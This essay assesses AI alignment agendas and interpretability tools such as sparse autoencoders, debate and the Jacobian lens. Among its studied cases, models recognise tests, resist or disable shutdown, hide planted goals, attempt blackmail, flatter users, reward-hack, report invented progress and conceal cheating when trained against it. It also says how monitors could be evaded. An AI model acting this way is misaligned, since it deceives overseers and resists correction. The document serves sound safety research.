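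Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested detectors under conditions where they expected understandable features to help, such as very few training examples or many wrong labels. The autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to the standard methods gave no consistent improvement. They also seemed useful for finding poor-quality data, until simpler methods did about as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* admits that promising results had repeatedly misled the researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to succeed, and that the advantage disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

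These were good tests of whether the method helps people detect a concept they can already name and label, but weaker tests of whether it can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and Engels said they could not rule out other uses. A few weeks after the Google DeepMind report, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track toward a kind of MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Google DeepMind had tested one tool on a practical task, while Amodei was judging the long-term prospects of a whole field.

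### Two laboratories change course

By July 2025 Nanda thought the most ambitious vision was probably dead, and in the interview with Wiblin described moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda saw no way to understand models deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level AI. Even if people understood 90% of what a model was doing, a plan to deceive them could be in the other 10%.

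Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, made this the team's policy. The team would work on problems that it thought people had to solve before very capable AI arrived, and judge its methods by measurable tasks on existing models. It gave several reasons for abandoning complete reverse-engineering as its main aim:

- The approximation errors of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away.
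- When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the experiment may give a misleading picture of what the first part did.
- Many methods suit short computations, but models now reason at length and use tools over many steps.
- Newer models show worrying behaviour that researchers can study directly, such as acting differently when they recognise a test.

Its main example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on tests for misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised the tests. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real conversation, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

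The team said that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether sparse autoencoders could make a network understandable, because it had been improving the trade-off between error and sparsity without knowing what a better score meant. It still thought the method useful, but not useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in it. One can accept this judgement about how far to pursue the method and still think the original decision to try it was sensible.

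Google DeepMind called complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and didn't say that everyone should stop working on it. Its proposal to judge this work by its practical payoffs is more debatable. If the approach's value depends on nearly complete understanding, a half-finished version may have little practical use even when the work is going well. The team wants results within about ten years and takes seriously the possibility that very capable AI will arrive in two to five, so its choice is reasonable on its own assumptions. As with MIRI's mathematics, a funder who expects to have longer could still support complete reverse-engineering.

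Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved over the past year from fully explaining networks toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that people increasingly needed the team's help. Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". Newer models also do more reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems.

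An agenda can narrow partly because it has become useful. Interpretability teams are now needed for work that nobody needed from them ten years ago, such as investigating a break-in by a language model. Lindsey's update is evidence that pursuing complete understanding is no longer the best use of this team's time, but it is weaker evidence about whether such understanding is possible.

### What the tools found

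The features were most useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. Researchers studying why models make things up came across features that seemed to show whether a model knew anything about a particular person or thing. Strengthening some of these features made the model invent answers to questions it would normally decline, while strengthening others made it say it didn't know the answers to easy questions.

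In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams to discover it. Sparse autoencoders helped some teams succeed, though a simple search of the training data by meaning later proved a strong alternative. Using related tools, researchers found that a model writing rhyming poetry may choose the rhyme before it writes the line. Nanda calls the autoencoders "pretty great" for coming up with unexpected hypotheses but says that simple methods beat them when people already know what they are looking for.

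Work on sparse autoencoders also continued after enthusiasm for them faded. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new version in June and still described the method as valuable. Treating the negative results as proof that the method was worthless would have been as wrong as expecting it to explain everything.

### A defence of the ambitious aim

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* makes the strongest recent case for complete understanding. It argues that networks were never as tangled as researchers believed. Cammarata, who thinks the field took a wrong turn when it adopted sparse autoencoders, had helped discover the best-known example of superposition, in which an image model seemed to hide information about cars among neurons for dogs. Cammarata later re-examined that example and found that no later part of the network read the supposedly hidden information.

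Some of the earlier confusion came from badly designed networks and weak tools. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model, were easy to understand. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to its design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. In early checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

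Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to how neurons develop. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

If Cammarata is right, sparse autoencoders were built to solve a problem that mostly did not exist. The 2025 results would then be evidence against the tool but not much evidence against the original aim, and researchers could go back to reading neurons directly. The early verdict that neurons were hopeless, based on evidence such as the typical score of 0 out of 14, would be wrong.

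Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much attention the rater pays to weak activity. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from knowing how billions of connections turn those responses into a decision. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and so has a stake in the field's prospects. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, but his interest is very little evidence about how neurons work.

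In another response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to their secret designs. testingthewaters also recalls that Elhage and colleagues wanted to understand networks partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description of a neuron may predict its activity very well on ordinary text but fail on the rare prompt that makes a model dangerous.

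Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activity in a certain kind of model raises its prediction error by only 2.9%. Bushnaq's warning about sparse autoencoders also applies here, because a small rise in this error can hide a large loss of ability. It would help to know how much less computing power it would take to train an equally weak model.

### Learning from human preferences

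Many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017) proposed training systems on people's judgements of their behaviour instead of on a written goal. OpenAI presented the method as a step toward safe AI, because a badly written goal can lead a system to do something its designers did not want.

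Their method showed a person two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. A reward model learned to give each clip a score R that predicted these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the person should prefer A about 73% of the time. The system then learned behavior that earned high scores. With about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated robot learned a backflip that nobody had known how to specify.

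OpenAI also reported that a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers warned that the method could be no better than people's ability to recognise good behaviour. This warning has held up well, since language models trained on human approval often flatter users or agree with their mistakes.

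In 2022 OpenAI used learning from human preferences to train language models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed later that year, and companies across the industry adopted the method. Hardly anyone now thinks of it as a separate safety agenda, because it has become an ordinary part of building a chatbot.

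People still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback was progress in safety. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on it, defended it in early 2023 as a simple, necessary first step toward supervising systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. He thought it had done little to speed up AI development. Critics replied that it had helped turn language models into popular products and so drawn money into a dangerous race. They also argued that it had made models seem better aligned than they were by training away the visible signs of trouble.

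Both sides can agree that the experiments were good and the technique is useful, but they disagree about what would have happened without it. If companies would have invented it a year later for commercial reasons, the 2017 researchers deserve only a year's worth of credit for making models more controllable and blame for making them more profitable.

### Debate and factored cognition

Learning from preferences works only if people can tell which answer is better. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, suggested having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judged. They hoped that pointing out a lie would be easier than defending one, and that telling the truth would therefore be the best strategy.

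A result from computer science encouraged the researchers who proposed debate. A judge with limited time can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single argument. Under ideal play, a debate would let the same judge settle problems in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class. In a small experiment, two players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an automatic judge. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

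Factored cognition, a related idea, splits a hard question into small ones that people can answer without seeing the whole problem. The research organisation Ought tested this with human workers, because AI systems could not yet do the task. In one experiment, a programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed it to someone new, who had only the notes and code that earlier programmers had left.

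Irving and Amanda Askell argued in 2019 that researchers should test debate on people for the same reason. The OpenAI experiments that followed showed that a dishonest debater could build a long argument for a false conclusion without either side being able to find the mistake. If one step in a hundred is wrong and the honest debater doesn't know which, challenging a step at random catches the mistake only 1% of the time. Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020.

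The original work then slowed. The three researchers who wrote the 2018 paper had all left OpenAI by early 2021, and Ought moved from its experiments to building Elicit, an AI research assistant that became a separate company in 2023. Other researchers kept testing debate on people. In 2022 a group at New York University found that reading short arguments for opposing answers did not help people answer difficult questions about a text.

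Longer debates did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had human debaters who could read the text argue before judges who could not. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong one. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who used AI systems as judges, found that debate was clearly better than having the judge answer directly mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. It is therefore uncertain how much debate would help a judge who can see all the evidence but isn't clever enough to understand it.

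In 2025 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, where Irving had become chief scientist, resumed work on the theory of debate. They sketched how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe, and listed what remained to be shown. Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras also proposed a new form of debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. One system splits a claim into smaller claims and a second estimates how likely each is to be true, so the second system no longer has to find the hidden mistake. Their guarantee depends on the assumption that small errors in these estimates don't change the final answer much, and nobody knows how often that holds for the questions people care about.

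### A negative result that few people followed

Sometimes a group abandons an area because of its own results. In December 2022 Redwood Research, a small AI safety organisation, published *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues), which proposed a strict test for explanations of neural networks.

Suppose researchers think that part of a network checks brackets in a text only by comparing the number of opening and closing ones. If they are right, the network should perform equally well when that part's activity is replaced with its activity on any other text that has the same numbers of opening and closing brackets. To test the explanation, the researchers make every replacement it permits and measure how much of the network's performance remains.

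They tried this on "induction heads", parts of a language model that help it continue repeated patterns and that many people thought they understood. The usual explanation preserved only about a third of the performance, while a more complicated one preserved most of it. A co-author later said that the paper's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, and that these led the group to leave the area within a few months.

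Redwood moved on to AI control, the study of how people could safely use a model that might be trying to sabotage them. Its departure had little effect on other interpretability researchers. Interest in sparse autoencoders grew rapidly in the following year. Two of the paper's authors, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, were still working on interpretability at other organisations when they joined the 2025 survey of open problems.

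The same evidence therefore led competent people to different choices. Redwood may have recognised early that explanations of networks were less complete than they seemed. But if it had persuaded the whole field to leave in 2023, nobody would have made the discoveries that came later. Redwood's choice made sense for a small group that had found work it preferred, but that doesn't mean the researchers who stayed were mistaken.

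### How agendas end

News that a group has "moved on" can mean several things, some of which give almost no evidence about whether its original idea was good.

| What happens | Example | What it says about the people who began the work |
|---|---|---|
| It fails a test | Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent | It counts against their judgement if they had been confident or had ignored earlier warnings. Running the test themselves counts in their favour |
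| Events overtake its assumptions | Interpretability methods for short computations, once models began to reason at length | It counts against them only if they could have seen the change coming |
| Others absorb it into ordinary practice | Learning from human preferences | They made something useful, which may or may not have made AI safer |
| It loses its people or money | Debate at OpenAI, and agent foundations at MIRI | Very little, unless people left because of the results |
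| It pauses and later resumes | Debate, and perhaps the direct study of neurons | They may have been right too early, or the newcomers may be repeating their mistake |

An agenda can end in more than one of these ways. Google DeepMind changed course after both a failed test and a change in what models could do. The failed test is better evidence about the researchers' judgement, because they had made a prediction and it was wrong, whereas nobody could reasonably blame them for failing to design methods in 2023 for models that didn't exist until 2025. The test is also better evidence of their honesty, because they published a result they had hoped not to find.

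How much difference the original contributors made also matters. One of the researchers who introduced sparse autoencoders to this field estimated about a year later that their report had advanced the agenda by between 0.1 and 4 months, because others were already developing the same method. If that is right, the report's contributors deserve little of the blame for the years the field spent on the agenda or of the credit for what it found. People tend to give most of the credit for an idea to whoever published it first, even if someone else would soon have published it.

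These cases cannot show how often AI safety research succeeds, because they are famous agendas, remembered for spreading widely, failing publicly or making a surprising comeback. Suppose 10 out of 100 agendas succeed, and people remember 8 of the successes but only 9 of the 90 failures. Successes then make up 47% of remembered agendas, although the true rate is 10%. Remembered agendas could also understate the success rate if people mostly remembered spectacular disappointments. To estimate a success rate, someone would have to start with a complete list, such as every alignment project that a funder supported in 2018, and find out what happened to each one.

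## Testing a contribution now

To judge a new alignment paper before later results arrive, a funder needs more than the success rate of past projects. Five checks can help. A funder can ask which open question the work should help answer, whether there is a proxy task, whether the work made predictions that could have failed, whether outsiders can build on it, and what it assumes about future AI. This order saves effort, because a reader who can't name the open question has little reason to continue.

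The Jacobian lens, a tool for reading concepts inside a language model, is a good contribution to test. Anthropic researchers published it in mid-2026, so it is too new to judge in hindsight, but others have already tested it, criticised it and released improved versions.

### How the Jacobian lens works

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, most of which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers that every layer of the network adds to, and the final list determines which token the model is likely to produce next. The lists in the middle layers are much harder to interpret. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, translate them into words that the model is ready to say, either now or later:

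1. Run the model on an ordinary text and pick a layer. Call its activity h.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in h would change each number in the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. This table of effects is called a Jacobian.
3. Do the same for 1,000 texts and average the tables to get J.
4. To read new activity, multiply it by J and apply the model's own output step, which gives every token a score. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading.

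J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

reading = output step (J × h)

The averaging separates what a pattern of activity means in general from how the model uses it in one text. Suppose that strengthening a pattern raises the score of "Paris" by 0.6 in one text out of ten, a quiz about capitals, and leaves that score unchanged in the other nine. It also raises the score of "France" by 0.3 in all ten. The average increase is 0.06 for "Paris" and 0.3 for "France", so the lens translates the pattern as "France".

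An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the output step directly to the middle layers. It is the obvious simple alternative, so the new lens has to outperform it.

### Find the question the work should move

A reader can start by writing down which open question the work is meant to help answer, and what people could do if the work succeeded. "How do language models work?" is too broad, since almost any result helps answer it a little. A better question is "Can an auditor discover that a model is considering something it has not written down?" Success would clearly mean that auditors with the new tool make such discoveries more often than auditors without it.

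One paper may address several questions. Anthropic asked an outside researcher for a public assessment of the lens, and *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) separates four claims:

- Models store some intermediate results of their reasoning in a shared "cognitive space".
- The Jacobian lens reads this space better than the logit lens does.
- The lens is useful in practice, for example in safety audits.
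- The space resembles the "global workspace" that, according to one theory of consciousness, makes information available to many parts of the brain at once.

The reviewer believed the first two claims, was somewhat persuaded that the lens is useful, and took no strong position on the comparison with the brain. A neuroscientist and a safety auditor could therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about how much the paper achieved. The claim that the lens is useful matters most for AI safety.

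It also helps to ask whether the work offers understanding or a better method. Google DeepMind thinks most insights into today's models have little direct value for safety, because future models will differ. It thinks the main value of these insights is in showing which methods work. On this view, finding a pattern for "France" in one model matters less than evidence that the same tool would find important patterns in the next one.

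This check can miss discoveries that answer a question nobody had asked. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. Researchers can also game the check by choosing the question after seeing the results. Comparing the paper with an earlier proposal or talk will sometimes expose this.

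### Look for a proxy task

Alignment researchers mostly want to know how a method will work on systems that don't exist yet. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's systems, chosen because success on it should indicate progress toward the real goal. In its 2025 statement on interpretability, Google DeepMind said its team starts with a real goal, such as identifying hidden goals in powerful future AI, and then picks a proxy task, such as finding a goal deliberately trained into a current model. The team tries the simplest methods first, including questioning the model, reading its written reasoning and using linear probes, and develops something new only if these fail.

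Simple methods are sometimes enough to explain a model's behaviour. In one experiment, a model solving maths problems learned that it would be shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and suspected that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing shutdown came before everything else, it always complied. A sophisticated tool that reached the same explanation would have added little. The explanation doesn't cover every model, though. In a follow-up by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even when given that instruction.

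The key criterion for a proxy task is whether success on it would change your mind about the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test full of such admissions but fail against a model that lies strategically.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new detector can catch strategic lies. Detectors that can catch them pass an easy test 95% of the time, and those that can't pass it 80% of the time. A pass should raise the reader's estimate only to about 23%. On a harder test, in which the model never admits to lying, the pass rates are 70% and 10%, and a pass should raise the estimate to about 64%. The harder test is much more informative, even though a good detector is more likely to fail it.

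### An audit with a planted flaw

Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a well-known test of this kind in 2025, the hidden-goal experiment in which sparse autoencoders helped some teams. They taught a model that the reward models used in its training had biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know about the flaw then investigated the model, and three found it. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and had no access to its internal activity or training data.

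Because Marks and colleagues had planted the goal themselves, they could tell whether each team's answer was right, which is rarely possible with an ordinary model. It also mattered that the teams didn't know the goal, since people who know the answer can easily see hints of it in ambiguous evidence.

Searching the training data by meaning was enough to find the planted goal, which points to a weakness in the test. Google DeepMind notes that a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, whereas a model that picked up a bad goal by accident would not have such documents in its training data. The result is good evidence that auditors can find a planted goal under favourable conditions, but much weaker evidence that they would find one that arose by accident.

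Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to the same model. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-scoring tokens for every category of prompt they tried, including neutral ones like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared in a similar model without the hidden goal, and the logit lens didn't show either word in the model that had it.

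The lens therefore beat the simple alternative. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew the hidden goal and were counting two words they expected to see. A blinded auditor would have had to notice that these words were important in a list that also included "assistant", "chat" and "bot". The reviewer was very impressed by the result but worried that training a flaw into a model can keep that subject active in the model all the time, which would make a planted flaw easier to find than a natural one.

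The lens has also suggested explanations for behavior in models with no deliberately trained flaw. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for interpretability research and received fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and instead reported research progress it had made up. While it read the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", as if the model had taken them for a prompt injection (text planted to hijack an AI system). The reviewer would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading.

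In tests with an automated auditor, the lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders in some settings but much worse at spotting models that cheated on their tasks or switched languages. The answers the auditor had to find came partly from another imperfect tool, so some may have been wrong. The reviewer expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them, and would like to know how often it raises false alarms.

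A score on a proxy task can also mislead people who never look at the outputs. *J-Lens*, a post by a self-described beginner, reports an attempt to reproduce the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The test scored each lens on how highly it ranked the token to which the model gave the highest probability of coming next. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in J, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, its top answer was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. It scored well because common tokens are often the right guess.

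### Does a better score mean better understanding?

Some researchers object that proxy tasks reward raising a score over understanding. Someone who studies a model's internals has to do a lot of extra work, but competes with people who skip it. If funding goes to the best score, they argue, a project that taught people something about neural networks but scored lower than a simpler method will end, and eventually people will recognise only higher scores as progress.

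Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can test understanding. Examples include the hidden-goal audit and predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving people. The team also allows for research driven by curiosity, but recommends that researchers stop after about two weeks to look for a task that could confirm what they think they have found. Its members disagree about how much research should be undirected.

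Jack Lindsey, who came up with the Jacobian lens with Wes Gurnee, uses such tasks mainly as a final check and is wary of focusing on them earlier. In a project Lindsey supervised, researchers spent a month or two exploring, with no clear goal, how models represent their own "assistant" character. They found a pattern they could then try to use practically, such as to make models harder to trick into misbehaving. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started with a list of tasks.

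So the reply shows that proxy tasks need not be shallow, but it doesn't show that all good research will have a good proxy task after two weeks, or even two years. Someone judging a young project should count success on such a task as strong evidence of progress and the lack of a task as weak evidence against it. The lack counts for more when the researchers promised practical results and have had time to deliver them.

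### Look for predictions that could have failed

Lakatos wanted a research programme to predict things that its rivals did not. A reader can apply the same test to a single paper by asking which result would have counted against the researchers' theory, and whether someone with a different theory would have expected the result they got.

Gurnee and colleagues believe that a model reasons silently with the same internal patterns it uses for things it might say. This led them to the odd prediction that teaching a model to give principled answers when interrupted and asked to reflect would make it behave better even when nobody interrupted it.

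To find out, they stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through about 10,000 tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on Anthropic's written principles. Then they tested it without interruptions. In one test, it had to report on work in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another, its instructions were to deceive users, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

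The reviewer liked the experiment but thought various theories of how models work could have suggested it. Training a model to write about honesty might make it more honest for many reasons. A follow-up was more specific to the theory. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for ethical words that the training had made more active, the trained model's score on the first test rose from 0.07 to 0.22, while the original model's score stayed at 0.25. On the second test, removing them raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the trained model's increase may have nothing to do with the training.

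Predictions are most useful when a rival explanation implies a different result. A model asked to name the capital of the country that makes champagne seems to represent "France" before it reaches "Paris", and researchers can change its answer by swapping "France" for another country in its internal activity. This might instead work because the patterns for France and Paris are similar, so that swapping one partly swaps the other. If so, swapping the country should work no better than swapping the answer directly. In the middle layers of Anthropic's model, swapping the country worked significantly better, which is evidence against the rival explanation.

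When the reviewer's group repeated this on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model anyone can download, swapping the answer worked better. The reviewer suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to make it reason in steps. This explanation may be right, but it came after the result, so someone should test it with a more capable model and harder questions.

Other results look like confirmed predictions but fit a less interesting explanation equally well. In a scenario that gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail an executive, Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens's patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model then called the scenario a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. Silent awareness of the test may have been restraining it, but the reviewer points out that removing these patterns may only stop the model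 from writing that the scenario is a test, and that this alone would change how it reasons afterwards.

Researchers can game this check by making many predictions and reporting only the ones that came true, or by making predictions so vague that few results could contradict them. The check also doesn't measure importance, since a bold prediction about neural networks can come true without helping anyone make AI safe.

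### See whether outsiders can build on the work

Praise from other researchers has all the problems of peer esteem. It is stronger evidence if they can use the work without its inventors' help, because they will often find out if a tool doesn't work.

Outsiders questioned the lens even before publication. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, had several rounds of discussion with Lindsey in May and June. According to their paper, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Anthropic changed its report partly in response to their queries.

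Anthropic then released its code and test prompts. The reviewer's group, which had seen a draft, built a lens for Qwen from 25 short texts instead of 1,000 and used it to replicate the core claims. The lens recovered English concepts from text in other languages and the intended word from a misspelling. The poetry and arithmetic experiments did not replicate, perhaps because the group made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

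The results on GPT-2 were worse. The logit lens did better at every layer of the smallest version and at all but one of the 23 layers tested in the next one. The tester had checked the code by replacing J with a table that changes nothing. This should reproduce the logit lens exactly, and it did. The results don't refute the original paper. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, the logit lens is known to work unusually well on it, and Gurnee and colleagues had said they did not know whether small models have a workspace. But the results are a good reason not to assume that the lens will work on any given model.

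The best sign of progress is that outsiders fixed a fault the inventors had identified. In roughly the first third of a network's layers, the lens produced mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues did not know whether the lens was missing something in those layers or there was nothing to find. *R-Lens*, a follow-up by Camila Blank and colleagues, changes the calculation by treating some steps as fixed when tracing effects back through the network, so that errors build up less.

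When a model read "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2, while the original lens found it only at layer 14. The improvement was greatest on the largest model tested and absent on the smallest ones. Removing the patterns for such intermediate concepts tested whether the model needed them. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens's patterns reduced accuracy much more than removing the original lens's did. At least some of the early noise therefore came from the original lens.

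In October, Anthropic announced another version, the J++ lens. It groups similar activity into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It also adopts the R-lens's correction and filters out spurious words. In preliminary tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens. The filter alone would not be a good reason to prefer it, because deleting spurious words makes a reading look cleaner without revealing anything new.

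Others have worked on the theory behind the lens or used it in their own research. Yan, Ding and colleagues, who work at or with the Chinese company Alibaba, analysed the lens in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) as a linear approximation to everything the later layers do, and used that analysis to improve its readings. *U-Space* (2026) adapts the lens to study when models are uncertain. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it as a ready-made tool, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends it to models that process images and video.

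That is a lot of activity for a few months, but the people involved are less independent of one another than they appear from the list. Blank had worked on the reviewer's replication, and Lindsey helped to develop both the original lens and the J++ lens. The tests of the R-lens also resemble those in the original paper, so both sets of tests could share a weakness.

Fast uptake is weak evidence that a contribution is good. Researchers quickly adopted and improved sparse autoencoders, well before practical tests gave disappointing results. A laboratory can encourage uptake by releasing convenient code and an attractive demonstration, and people will use a tool that is easy to run whether or not it is accurate. Judging by uptake is also unfair to research that depends on secret models or data, because outsiders cannot build on it however good it is.

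### Ask what the work assumes about future AI

A method can work on every current model and still fail on the future models that people worry about most. Google DeepMind assumes that the first truly dangerous systems will be fairly similar to today's language models. It acknowledges that anyone who expects something very different should be less enthusiastic about nearly all experimental safety research.

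More specific assumptions are easier to examine. To rely on the Jacobian lens for detecting dangerous plans in a future model, people would have to assume at least the following:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The important concepts have one-token names | A plan may depend on an idea that takes several words to express. Even "prompt injection" appears in the readings as two separate tokens |
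| The model reasons in a form close to human language | Developers may train models to reason at length in numbers alone, and these could drift away from words |
| Bad behaviour requires deliberate reasoning | With enough training, it could become automatic and bypass the patterns that the lens reads |
| Nobody trains the model to produce innocent readings | A developer might penalise suspicious words and so teach the model to hide them |

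Gurnee and colleagues warn about missing names and automatic behaviour, and the reviewer raises the problem of reasoning in numbers. The worry about training has a precedent in a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who found that training a model not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its cheating without removing it.

If each of the four assumptions independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 41%. How much this matters depends on the intended use. A tool that helps auditors notice some problems can be valuable even if it often fails, but a tool meant to prove that there is no hidden plan must not miss one. Gurnee and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that monitoring with the lens would be sufficient. The lens could still become more valuable if, as the reviewer expects, models do more of their reasoning without writing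 it down.

Researchers can game this check by listing only the assumptions that nobody doubts. Critics can abuse it by thinking of enough ways for a method to fail that they can dismiss any method. To compare methods fairly, critics need to apply the same check to the alternatives. For example, reading a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes down what matters.

On the evidence available in December 2026, auditors of large language models have good reason to use the Jacobian lens or its successors to suggest explanations, but not to call a model safe because the readings show nothing suspicious. They would learn more from a blinded audit in which only some of the teams had the lens than from another new application of it.

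### When there is only argument

Some alignment research offers nothing to measure, such as an argument that a certain kind of AI would deceive its makers, or an overall strategy for building AI safely. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, classifies research by how people can check it. They can check empirical research against experiments and mathematical research by going through the proofs. He calls both of these "normal science" and thinks people have a good record of judging them. Work that aims only to improve a clear score, which he calls "number go up", is even easier to judge.

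Conceptual research is work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements tend to last much longer than in the sciences. The category depends on how people can check the work, not on the talent it takes to produce it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

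Many projects can be tested only in part. Mathematicians could check MIRI's proofs in 2016, but whether the theorems would help with AI safety was largely a matter of argument. Research can also become testable later. When people first discussed whether a model might pretend to share its makers' goals, they had to rely on argument. Researchers have since been able to study such behaviour in experiments because models have become more capable.

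When a contribution rests only on argument, reviewers can still judge smaller pieces of that argument. Carlsmith observes that philosophers who disagree about a big question often agree on whether an argument is new or an objection is strong. A funder could therefore ask people who reject a paper's conclusion to identify the weakest step in its argument, then ask people who accept the conclusion how serious that weakness is.

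A funder can also test the judges. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and checking whether AI can help people find mistakes they could not find alone. This resembles the hidden-goal audit, with a flawed argument in place of a flawed model. Suppose reviewers read 50 sound arguments and 50 with a planted mistake, and they approve 40 of the sound ones and 10 of the flawed ones. If half of all arguments are sound, an argument they approve has an 80% chance of being sound. If only a fifth are sound, the chance drops to 50%.

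Forecasting ability can also be tested. Researchers can ask an AI system that has seen no data from after a certain date to predict events that have since happened, then compare its predictions with what occurred. Carlsmith also proposes simulating a simple society, asking for forecasts of its future, and then running the simulation to check them. It is uncertain how much success on either test would show about a forecaster's ability to foresee the effects of an AI unlike any that exists.

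People can also judge an argument by how it was produced. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one that good. The same alibi would be poor evidence from a much cleverer suspect. Similarly, an AI system trained to please its readers may produce arguments that exploit their biases. When the author is a person, this kind of judgement depends heavily on reputation, which has its own problems.

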